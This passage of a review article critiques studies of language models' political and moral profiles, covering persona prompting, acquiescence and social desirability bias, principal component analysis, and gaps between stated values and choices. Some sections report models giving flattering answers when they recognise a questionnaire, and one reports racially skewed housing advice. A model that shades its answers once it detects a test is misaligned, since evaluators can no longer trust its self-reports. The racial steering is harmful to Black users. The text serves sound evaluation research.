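The size of the shifts is hard to compare with human data. Very few people reject care outright, so the gap between fully endorsing and fully rejecting it is far wider than the range found in American politics. The study's human comparison covered only utilitarianism (judging acts by their total benefit) and deontology (judging them by duties and rules), not the five foundations, and had 30 people in each group. People who leaned utilitarian were 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who didn't, while the corresponding shifts in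 the models were 2.35 and 1.95. Deontology was associated with more left-wing and libertarian positions in both people and models. The directions agree for both theories, but the paper reports no significance test for the human differences.

Yuan and colleagues measured the models' political positions but didn't ask them for a label. Their experiment also can't show that a model's politics depend on its own values, because on economics the shifts are almost identical whether the profile is presented as the model's own or someone else's. The simplest explanation is that in both cases the model infers what politics would go with such a profile.

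### From moral values to a label

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, did ask for a label. To prepare an experiment on Spain's general election of November 2026, they needed to sort 791 personas into left, centre and right. A language model had written the personas' biographies from variables in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and none had a political label. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b played all the personas.

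The 350 personas in the moral set had scores on the revised MFQ and answers to all 36 of its items. The 441 personas in the cultural set had only two numbers besides the biography, which placed them on a map of the world's cultures. One number ran from concern with survival and material security to concern with self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Each persona placed itself in Spanish politics on a scale from 1 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right), using a question adapted from Spain's official opinion surveys.

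In the moral set, the correlation between self-placement and care was −0.87, so personas that valued care more placed themselves further left. The correlation was −0.67 for equality, 0.67 for proportionality, 0.59 for authority, 0.43 for loyalty and 0.21 for purity. Atari and colleagues found correlations in the same directions among people in 19 countries. In the cultural set, personas that valued self-expression more also placed themselves further left (−0.60), but secular values were almost uncorrelated with self-placement (−0.06).

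How the researchers chose the personas probably inflated these correlations. For each political topic, they selected personas with high, middle and low scores on the relevant values, which made extreme combinations common. On a scale from 1 to 5, one group of 50 averaged 5.0 on care, 4.7 on equality and 2.3 on proportionality, and all 50 placed themselves on the left. Another group averaged 1.2 on both care and equality and 4.8 on proportionality, and all 50 placed themselves on the right. A random sample of people would contain few such extreme cases. Because the three values varied together, the study also can't show which one the model relied on.

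In the cultural set, 180 of the 441 personas (41%) answered exactly 5, compared with 17% of the moral set and 22% of respondents in the official survey of October 2026. A 5 looks like the middle of the scale, although a scale from 1 to 10 has no single midpoint. Two coordinates and a biography give the model much less information than 36 answers about morality, so many of these 5s may mean that it had too little information to place the persona. Most of the personas also weren't Spanish, which makes a question about Spanish politics harder to answer, and unlike the survey's respondents, they couldn't reply "don't know".

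In the cultural set, the label is informative on average, with a strong correlation of −0.60, but it gives little information about many individual personas because 180 of them gave the same answer, 5. Yeste and colleagues asked each persona only once, with a single wording, so it is unknown how many would have given the same number again.

### Why conservative personas fit less well

Both Münker and Smith-Vaniz et al. found a weaker match for conservatives. In Smith-Vaniz et al.'s data, models given a conservative persona scored too high on loyalty, authority and purity. This counts against one possible explanation, that the models' default left lean persists under the persona, because that would make these scores too low.

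The same seems to be true of most of Münker's models, even though Münker interprets the poor fit as a left-leaning bias. The paper gives only distances from human groups, but these contain a clue. If a persona scores above a group on every foundation, its distance from that group is

distance = persona's average score − group's average score

The distance should then shrink by the same amount for every such model when the comparison moves from liberals to moderates, and again from moderates to conservatives. In the American sample, the conservative personas of eight of the 12 models show this pattern, with drops of 0.37 and 0.35. Such a match is very unlikely unless their scores were above (or below) those of all three groups on all five foundations. They must have been above, because liberals have the lowest average of the three groups and were the furthest from these personas. The conservative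 persona of Llama 3 70B averaged 1.85 points more than American moderates, on a scale from 0 to 5. It must have agreed with almost everything, including the statements about care and fairness.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence against a left lean that is hard to shift. The researchers had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 synthetic characters. Without a political label, the characters mostly ended up on the libertarian left, so some of the lean remains when a model is given an ordinary biography. But when the researchers added the words "right-authoritarian", every model moved in that direction on both axes. The three largest moved by 4.7 to 5.6 points on economics and about 7 on social questions. The label "left-libertarian" moved them by less than 2.5 points on either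 axis, and three of the four small models moved right on economics.

Characters that start on the left have more room to move right, so the difference between the two labels doesn't show that the right is easier for models to play. Both labels also name a corner of the test's chart, which makes them more like instructions than "conservative" is. Even so, an explicit label overcomes the lean so easily that the lean is a poor explanation for the conservative mismatch.

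Stereotyping explains more of the exaggeration. People also exaggerate when they play a part, as Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) found in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*. The 2,212 volunteers, the same ones Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used, each completed some questionnaires as themselves and others as "a typical liberal" or "a typical conservative". They got the direction of the differences right but overstated their size, for their own side as well as the other. On the agreement statements, the volunteers' own answers put liberals 1.65 points above conservatives on P. When they answered as typical liberals and conservatives, the gap was 2.89, close to the 2.60 that models produced with biographies.

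(The human gap of 1.33 in Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' comparison is smaller, apparently because they averaged in the relevance ratings. The paper describes giving the models only agreement statements, so its exact differences should be treated as approximate. The biographies exaggerate the gap by either standard.)

Other persona studies support this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that, on three US political surveys, models given personas are more polarised than real respondents and vary less within each party. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) suggests that a party label and a question may be enough to trigger a partisan stereotype, without any other information.

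But the models' caricature of conservatives differs from the human one. When the volunteers imagined a typical conservative, they put care and fairness 0.26 and 0.50 points below real conservatives' scores on the agreement statements. The models with conservative labels or biographies raised both. Stereotyping can therefore explain the high authority and purity scores, but a general rise in agreement is needed to explain the care and fairness scores.

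The human data might also be at fault. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues point out that their sample dates from 2009 and contained far more liberals than conservatives. The imbalance makes the conservative average less precise but doesn't bias it, and 500 conservatives are enough for a reasonable estimate. More seriously, the volunteers included too many people who were only slightly conservative, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge in the stereotype study. A representative group might score higher on the binding foundations.

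This could account for only a small part of the mismatch. On the agreement statements, the most conservative volunteers scored 0.35 points higher on authority than conservatives as a whole, and 0.23 higher on purity. The models with conservative biographies were 1.38 points too high on both. The most conservative volunteers also scored slightly lower on care and fairness, so using them as the target would make those two mismatches larger. In Münker's comparison, the match was weaker for conservatives in all three human samples, including the Korean one.

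The best explanation is therefore that the models both exaggerate and tend to agree more with everything. It seems that a short label mostly raises overall agreement, while a biography adds exaggeration. None of these studies used reverse-worded statements, which would help to separate the two effects.

### What a convincing persona shows

When a model told that it is a liberal gives a liberal's answers, it is using what it learned from text about how liberals think. So if an assistant in the default condition calls itself neutral but has liberal scores, the mismatch is probably not because it hasn't learned any link between the word "liberal" and those scores.

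However, a model that can connect labels and values may not do so when it describes itself. In the Spanish study, the prompt listed each persona's values, and the model only had to read them and choose a number. An assistant that answers as itself has no such list and may instead give a stock reply learned in post-training.

An experiment could connect the two conditions. A researcher would collect a model's default answers to a moral questionnaire, show them to the same model in a new conversation as the answers of an unnamed respondent, and ask which political label fits. The researcher would also ask the model for its own label. If the model calls the respondent liberal and itself neutral, it can correctly label its own answers but doesn't apply that label to itself.

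## Testing whether one response habit lies behind many scores

A model's stated label may match its measured profile in the default condition for reasons other than its politics. Most models may lean the same way because developers train them on similar text and reward similar answers. A single model may also have a habit, such as preferring high numbers, that shifts its scores on many tests at once.

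When models share a political lean, the match between their stated identities and measured values can look better supported than it is. If 20 models all call themselves liberal and all score as liberal, that counts as 20 matches, but it doesn't show whether a model with different scores would have described itself differently. If developers had trained the same models to call themselves neutral, the same scores would have produced 20 mismatches.

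A habit of picking high numbers whatever the question can also make a model's political label and moral profile agree or disagree, and neither result is then evidence about its politics. On a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative), a model with this habit might rate itself 6. It would also rate everything on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) near the top, which produces the flat profile associated with conservatives, so its label and profile would agree. If the researcher reversed the label scale so that 7 meant strongly liberal, the same habit would produce a liberal label, and the two would disagree.

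### A preference for one end of the scale

Psychologists detect such habits with statements that point in opposite directions. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". If F is a respondent's average answer to the statements worded towards a trait, R the average answer to those worded against it, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

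bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier who answers 4 to a statement about being worried and 2 to its opposite has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Across people, F and R were negatively correlated, from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait, as they should be when people respond to the content. Across models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is

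bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between F and R. This gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

Some models favoured the top of the scale and others the bottom, so the bias isn't simply acquiescence. A model can also favour a particular word. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, four of the five models answered "no" more often in English, even when the question was "Do you disagree?" and "no" meant agreement.

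A habit of answering in one direction also makes a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them behavioural tasks, to the five personality scales. When all or nearly all items pointed the same way, the models' Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. When the items were balanced between the two directions, alpha fell to about zero. The MFQ wasn't among the 29 measures, but all its scored items point the same way, so a high alpha on it would be little evidence of a coherent trait.

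These results don't show that every model lacks a profile of its own. The bias share can be high because response habits vary a lot or because traits vary little, and the models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint. The sample also included many small models, and five of the 56 gave every personality item the same number. Excluding those five lowered the correlations only to between 0.55 and 0.74. The ten commercial models averaged about half the bias of the open-weight ones (0.23 against 0.48), but still more than the average person (0.09).

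The wording of the Political Compass Test limits how much a fixed response habit could affect political scores. Törnberg and Schimmel coded 36 of its 62 statements as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and six as non-political. On their scale from −2 to 2, a model that always answered "agree" would score (36 − 20)/62 = +0.26, and one that always answered "strongly disagree" would score −0.52. Five of their six models scored −1.10 or lower by default, further left than any fixed answer could put them. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, scored −0.42, which is within the range of fixed-answer scores.

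The imbalance is almost entirely on the social axis, which has 25 right-coded statements and ten left-coded ones. The economic axis has 11 right-coded and ten left-coded statements, so a habit of agreeing with statements would barely change a model's economic score. Such a habit is therefore unlikely to explain the close agreement between economic scales that Sakhawat and colleagues found, but it could distort comparisons on the social axis.

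### Principal component analysis

Researchers who have scores from many tests can check whether the scores move together by using principal component analysis. They first standardise each test, so that the models' average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The method then finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most:

component score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k

Here z is a model's standardised score on a test, k is the number of tests, and the squares of the weights w must add up to 1. Dividing the variance of the component score by k gives the share of the total variation that the component captures. The scores below are invented.

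| Model | Empathy | Anxiety | Need for order | Respect for authority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| C | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

In this table, all four weights are 0.5, so a model's component score is twice the average of its four scores. The first component captures about 64% of the variation. Model D is above average on all four measures, and model A is below average on all of them. D might really be empathetic, anxious, orderly and respectful of authority, or it might just tend to pick higher numbers than the other models do. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it only measures how the scores move together.

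It also can't detect a lean that all the models share. Adding five points to every model's raw authority score wouldn't change the table, because standardising removes the average.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) carried out this analysis on 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires about personality, emotion, thinking style, mental health, relationships, values and well-being. Each request contained one item and its response scale, and the model had to reply with a whole number. In the main condition, the prompt didn't specify who was answering.

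The first component explained 47.1% of the variation between models, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. With 50 models and 45 unrelated questionnaires, chance alone would produce a first component that explained about 8%. Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 had a correlation with the first component above 0.50 or below -0.50. The correlations for an empathy questionnaire (0.946) and a mindfulness questionnaire (0.938) were among the highest.

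Models from the same developer sometimes scored very differently. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest component score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52.

The 47.1% refers to summary scores, not to the models' individual answers. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one number by weighting its items according to a main dimension in the models' own answers, so the result differs from the score the published key would give. For the MFQ, the procedure merges all five foundations, and apparently the two catch items, into a single score. If an answering habit is the main difference between models within each questionnaire, this procedure will pick it out 45 times, which will make the first component large.

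### What the component might measure

Plisiecki and colleagues tried to interpret the component in three ways, starting with the meanings of the words in the items. For each item, they calculated the correlation between the models' answers and their component scores, then tested whether the item's vocabulary predicted that correlation. The correlation tended to be higher for items related to words such as "dizziness", "trembling" and "grief", and lower for items related to words such as "membership" and "catering". This suggested that models with high component scores are more willing to claim feelings and bodily sensations. However, vocabulary explained only about 7% of the variation in the correlations across 1,324 items.

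The individual items seem to correlate with the component score in different directions. Agreement with "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" goes with a high score, whereas "How I dress is important to me" has a strongly negative correlation. Part of this difference may come from how the answers were coded. Seven of the ten most negative items come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose standard form runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). The correlations appear to use the raw numbers. If so, a negative correlation on these items means that agreement goes with a high component score.

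Next, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about an item because some claim human experience and others don't, this instruction should bring their answers closer together. It did reduce the typical variance between models, by about 61%. For each item, the researchers then calculated

variance ratio = variance in the main condition / variance when answering as a human

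The ratio was about 13 for an item about hearing a voice in the mind while reading. An average of each model's answers from the main condition, with more weight on items with higher ratios, correlated with the component at r = 0.864.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because both scores come from the same answers. The weights are all positive and the formula doesn't reverse-score any items, so a model that favours high numbers would get a high average whatever the items were about. An unweighted average would show how much the weighting adds. Still, a fixed preference for high numbers should persist when a model answers as a human, so the large drop in variance suggests that the differences between models depend at least partly on whom the answers are supposed to describe.

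Finally, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated items on six properties, and 289 of these items could be matched to the component. In a regression that included all six properties, two had clear effects. Items about inner life had higher correlations with the component (standardised coefficient 0.233), and items that make the respondent look good had lower ones (−0.406). Models at the high end therefore seem more willing to claim inner experience and to agree with unflattering statements. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that post-training may cause this, by teaching models to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human.

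Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation across items in how strongly each was related to the component. The 47.1% concerns differences between models, so the 22.1% is not a share of it. The 22.1% also doesn't measure how much acquiescence matters, because a habit of agreeing with everything would raise the correlations of all items together, and the regression would absorb that in its constant term. The interpretation is plausible, but most of the variation across items remains unexplained.

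### Whether it extends to moral and political scores

The 45 questionnaires included several moral and political ones: the MFQ, the Right-Wing Authoritarianism Scale, the Social Dominance Orientation scale (which measures support for group hierarchy) and the Schwartz Values Survey. The finding is therefore relevant to moral and political profiles, but it is unclear how strongly it applies to them. The paper singles out six questionnaires with especially high correlations, and none of them is moral or political. Thirteen questionnaires correlated with the component at 0.50 or less, and these could include all 11 in the group on values and attitudes. None of the questionnaires listed is a simple left-right self-placement.

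A study of labels could check for a common habit directly. It would measure the habit H with separate, balanced items, then calculate how closely the label L and the measured position M are related once H is held constant:

r(L,M | H) = (r_LM − r_LH × r_MH) / √((1 − r_LH²)(1 − r_MH²))

If L and M correlate at 0.5 and each correlates with H at 0.7, the adjusted correlation is 0.02, so the habit accounts for almost all of the match. A habit can also hide a match. If L and M are uncorrelated, but H correlates with one at 0.5 and with the other at −0.5, the adjusted correlation is 0.33.

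The items that measure H should have nothing to do with politics. Adjusting for the component derived from the 45 questionnaires could remove some real political differences, because some of those questionnaires are political.

### Answers that look good

Reverse-worded items don't detect social desirability bias. A model that gives flattering answers about itself will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", so the formulas above count those answers as evidence of a trait.

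Older tests measure social desirability with statements so flattering that they are unlikely to be true. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", from the Marlowe-Crowne scale, and asks models whether such statements are true of them. The more flattering answers a respondent gives, the higher the score. A person who claims to be always willing to admit mistakes is probably exaggerating, but developers train assistants to admit them, so the same claim from a model may be partly accurate.

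*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) used a better test, comparing a model with itself. It varied how many items from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire appeared in one prompt. When the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five items.

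Rewording every item in the opposite direction cut GPT-4's shift by about half, to 0.54 standard deviations. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, can therefore explain some of the shift but probably not all of it. These models are now several generations old, but a study that sends all the items together may still get a more flattering profile than one that sends them separately.

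Models' answers could also look more coherent because the models recognise the test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that the trait an item was meant to measure accounted for about half of the variation in models' ratings on a values questionnaire and a personality questionnaire. Scores based on the models' probabilities when generating text showed no such pattern. One possible reason for the difference is that the models recognise related questionnaire items and answer them alike.

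Social desirability, the tendency to give the most acceptable answer, could even explain why a model calls itself neutral but scores like a liberal on a moral questionnaire. For an assistant, "neutral" is probably the most acceptable political label, and the most acceptable questionnaire answers probably express strong concern for care and fairness, as liberals' answers tend to.

#### Choosing between equally desirable statements

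One remedy is to make the model choose between two statements that sound equally good or equally bad. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a Big Five questionnaire this way. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and an optimisation program selected 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair measured different traits, and their ratings differed by at most 0.18. The program paired "Respect others" (agreeableness) with "Remain calm under pressure" (low neuroticism), both rated 9.00, and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties", both rated 1.03.

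The respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement is more accurate. Simply counting the choices would give every respondent the same total, so a gain on one trait would force a loss on another. Okada and colleagues instead estimated the trait scores that best explained the whole set of choices. In their model, each answer depends on

(u_R − u_L)/√2

where u_R and u_L are how well the right and left statements fit the respondent's traits.

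Nine models each played 50 personas with known personality profiles and were told either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved scores in the desirable direction for every model and trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. This was a large reduction, although some models still shifted noticeably and a nonsignificant shift isn't necessarily zero.

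The matched pairs recovered the assigned personalities less accurately than the rating scales did, although most correlations with the true profiles stayed above 0.50. The comparison somewhat favored the rating scales, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 choices. Because the models were playing personas and following explicit instructions, the study can't show how much social desirability affects their default answers.

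The same approach could work for moral foundations, by pairing a care statement with an equally desirable authority statement. The difficulty is deciding who should judge desirability. A pair that seems balanced to a liberal may not seem balanced to a conservative, and language models that lean left may also be poor judges. Conservatives and liberals should rate the statements separately, and researchers should use only the pairs that both groups consider balanced.

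### A lean that models share

Matched pairs and reversed items test for habits in how a model answers. To find a lean shared across models, researchers have to look at the models' average scores, which principal component analysis discards. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, measured these averages by having eight models role-play 20 scenarios, such as a city installing AI cameras to prevent muggings. Each scenario had four stages that put increasing pressure on the model to take a stance, followed by a reflection out of character. Three models, including two of the eight being tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1), scored the replies from 0 to 20 on five traits classed as liberal, such as egalitarianism, and five classed as conservative, such as deference to authority.

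According to the paper's text, the liberal traits averaged 16.4 and the conservative ones 9.34, with little difference between models on most traits. In its table of scores for each model, the averages are closer, at 14.1 and 10.9, and the models differ more. Most of that difference comes from Grok, which averaged 8.8 on the liberal traits and 12.5 on the conservative ones. The other seven models averaged 14.9 and 10.6.

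The benchmark counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal trait and "moral certainty" as a conservative one, so an assistant that merely hedges would look more liberal. But leaving out both traits makes the gap between the averages slightly wider, at 13.9 against 10.2, so they don't explain the gap.

A bigger concern is that the judges may score replies as more liberal than they are. On an overall scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), Grok averaged −8 and the other seven models between 25 and 39. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced reply, it scored 15.5. About half of the seven models' average score of 30 may therefore come from where the judges put the centre. The three judges agreed closely with one another, but they could all share the same lean.

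A left lean probably remains after allowing for this, at least in role-play. The seven models other than Grok are fairly close together, much as models were on the Swiss questionnaire. If researchers asked all eight models for their political labels, the correlation between label and score would therefore depend heavily on what Grok called itself.

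## Checking stated values against judgments, choices and advice

Moral questionnaires mostly collect general statements, such as how much fairness matters to the respondent. Researchers have compared models' statements with output closer to ordinary use: ratings of specific wrongs, choices between two actions in a dilemma, and written advice. They used questionnaire scores or rankings of values as the self-reports, and none asked the models for a political label.

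Many of these studies borrow economists' distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) ask language models about a general principle and then give them specific cases. GPT-4.1, for example, said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. When a self-driving car was about to hit five people, it chose to swerve if that meant hitting one person but not if it meant hitting two, though swerving would save more lives in both cases.

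Such comparisons only work if the general and specific questions are about the same thing. Another of Gu and colleagues' general questions is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the follow-up, the model plays a man called Peter and has to say which of two women he likes. A mismatch between a claim about people in general and an answer given in role-play isn't evidence about the model's own values.

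### Ratings of specific wrongs

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ and 68 moral vignettes in the same conversation. They called a model hypocritical if it endorsed a value in the abstract but didn't condemn violations of it, for example if it rated fairness as highly relevant but judged that an athlete who took a shortcut in a marathon did nothing wrong.

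Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-4 and Claude 200 times each, presenting the vignettes before the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in half the runs. They kept 189 valid runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. Treating each run as one participant, they used the MFQ scores to predict the vignette ratings. In an earlier human sample, the MFQ had explained 17% to 38% of the variation in ratings, and the score for the matching foundation was always a significant predictor. In the two models, the MFQ explained about 10% at most. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of every kind of violation, but its fairness score didn't predict even its ratings of unfairness. The researchers concluded that both models behaved as hypocrites.

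That conclusion doesn't follow, because 158 runs of Claude don't vary the way 158 people do. People differ in how much they care about fairness, and the regression tests whether those differences predict their vignette ratings. Runs of a single model differ largely by chance. Suppose a model rates fairness at about 4.5 out of 5 and condemns cheating in every run, with a little random variation in both. Its answers would be consistent, but its MFQ scores would explain almost none of the variation in its vignette ratings.

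A better test would compare many models on both the MFQ and the vignettes. Kirgis used only the vignettes, and the results agree with other studies' MFQ scores on care and fairness but less well on the binding foundations. Kirgis also measured the moral language in the models' explanations of their ratings. xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the differences between developers broadly resembled those in the ratings. However, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which tested 13 models on moral dilemmas, found that some gave sophisticated justifications for choices it classed as a less advanced stage of moral reasoning.

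Vignettes are more concrete than questionnaire items, but a model's training text may include the same scenes or very similar ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models reproduced people's ratings of 30 published scenarios. When the researchers altered a few words to change the meaning, the models' ratings barely changed. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, whereas the models rated the two campaigns about the same. These were fairly weak models, including GPT-3.5, and newer ones may do better. But researchers who use only the published vignettes can't tell whether a model is responding to the details or recognising a familiar type of scene.

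### Choices in dilemmas

A model can rate every value highly on a questionnaire, but a dilemma forces it to give up one value for another. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this to rank 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, in two ways for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To get the stated ranking, they asked each model to choose between two named values, as in "Which is more important to uphold: privacy or care?" Every pair of the 16 values appeared in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 16 × 15 × 5 = 1,200 questions.

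For the revealed ranking, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled each of the two possible actions with the values that support it. When a model picks an action, the values behind it win a contest against the values behind the other. Chiu and colleagues turned these results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In its standard form, the expected result for value A against value B is

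E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a value's current rating. After the contest, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. A win against a highly rated value therefore counts for more.

They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d the difference between a value's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five values.

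| Value | Rank when asked | Rank from choices | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Care | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Freedom | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Creativity | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. Moving a single value from last to first reduces the correlation to zero, even though the other four values are in the same order in both rankings.

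In the real data, the correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Privacy ranked 14th in the models' stated values and first in their choices. That difference alone would only lower a perfect correlation across 16 values to 0.73, so the rankings must disagree about many other values too. Neither correlation is significantly different from zero, because with 16 values it would have to be about 0.5 in either direction. As far as these data can show, the models' stated rankings were unrelated to their choices, not opposite to them.

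A study with more values found a closer match, although its headline suggests otherwise. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria, to make 132 settings. In each setting, seven models said how far they agreed with each of 56 values, then chose between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. Shen and colleagues measured the match by an F1 score, by the average distance between the two answers, and by ranking the values from the largest gap to the smallest. The F1 score is

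F1 = 2B/(2B + M)

where B is the number of cases in which the model both rejected the value and chose the action against it, and M is the number of mismatches. The best model, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.564 and the worst, GPT-3.5, 0.179.

The models' statements and actions matched in 81% to 86% of cases. The F1 scores are much lower because F1 ignores cases where a model accepted a value and acted on it, which were the large majority. That majority also inflates raw agreement, because two answers that are nearly always "yes" will usually match by chance. The published figures imply a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of roughly 0.47 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 apparently chose the action that expressed the value about 97% of the time, whatever it had said about the value, which looks more like an answering habit than a set of values.

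The labels on the actions are another source of error. For example, one action labelled as endorsing "social power" at work is making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and holding people to deadlines. A model can reject social power and still choose that action because it describes competent management. Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas have the same weakness. Their human raters agreed that the labelled values supported the actions (4.25 out of 5 on average), but a value can support an action without being the reason a model chose it.

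People's statements and choices don't match perfectly either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard questionnaire on ten values, followed by dilemmas based on Reddit posts asking for advice, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With ten values, that difference is far too small to show that models are less consistent than people. When told which value to express, the four models tested picked the right action 88.7% of the time, so the mismatch doesn't seem to come from failing to recognize which action expresses which value.

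The choices also depend on details that have little to do with a model's general values. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 19 of 22 models tended to follow the moral rule in the basic version of each dilemma. Most shifted towards breaking it when the researchers added consequences, emotional details or a personal relationship. A ranking of values inferred from a model's choices therefore depends partly on which dilemmas the researchers wrote.

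### Advice and other everyday tasks

Most people don't ask an assistant to choose between two lettered options. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their responses to practical tasks, including free-text ones. They used three tests designed for people and paired each with a task. The 17 models they tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and open-weight models from four other families.

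| Test | Task | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Use of words that fit gender stereotypes |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Neighbourhood recommendations in ten US cities | How much better off the areas suggested to white users are than those suggested to Black users |
| MFQ | Advice on 227 moral dilemmas | Share of dilemmas in which the advice supports the foundation |

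The advice dilemmas came from an existing collection and from Reddit. GPT-4o labeled whether each piece of advice recommended a given action, and its labels matched human judgments in 88% of a sample of 100.

The tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (correlation 0.47). Models that scored higher on authority in the MFQ scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that scored higher on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). All three correlations have the predicted sign, but with only 17 models, none is statistically significant on the usual two-sided test.

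The models' test scores did not match their behaviour. For each of the five foundations, the correlation between a model's MFQ score and its advice was negative or weakly positive. The sexism and racism scores had weakly to strongly negative correlations with behaviour, so the models that behaved worst tended to get the best test scores. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't. They also point to the difference between picking a number and writing freely.

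The task scores also have problems, which make the negative correlations less alarming. The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so praising "her work" adds a communal word to a letter but praising "his work" doesn't. This would raise every model's sexism score regardless of what the letters say about the candidates. Each score is an average over five word categories, and the scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, where 1 means no bias. If the other four categories showed no bias, a ratio of 3.5 for communal words would produce an average of 1.5.

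On the housing task, larger models in a family tended to show a larger gap between white and Black users. For the Qwen 2.5 models, the gap rose from 0.86 in the smallest to 3.21 in the largest. Steering people by race requires information about which neighbourhoods are well off, and the smallest Gemma model, with a gap of 0.01, may lack it. Larger models might have learned both this information and the acceptable answers on a racism test, which would produce a negative correlation. The steering harms Black users whatever the cause, and the test failed to reveal it.

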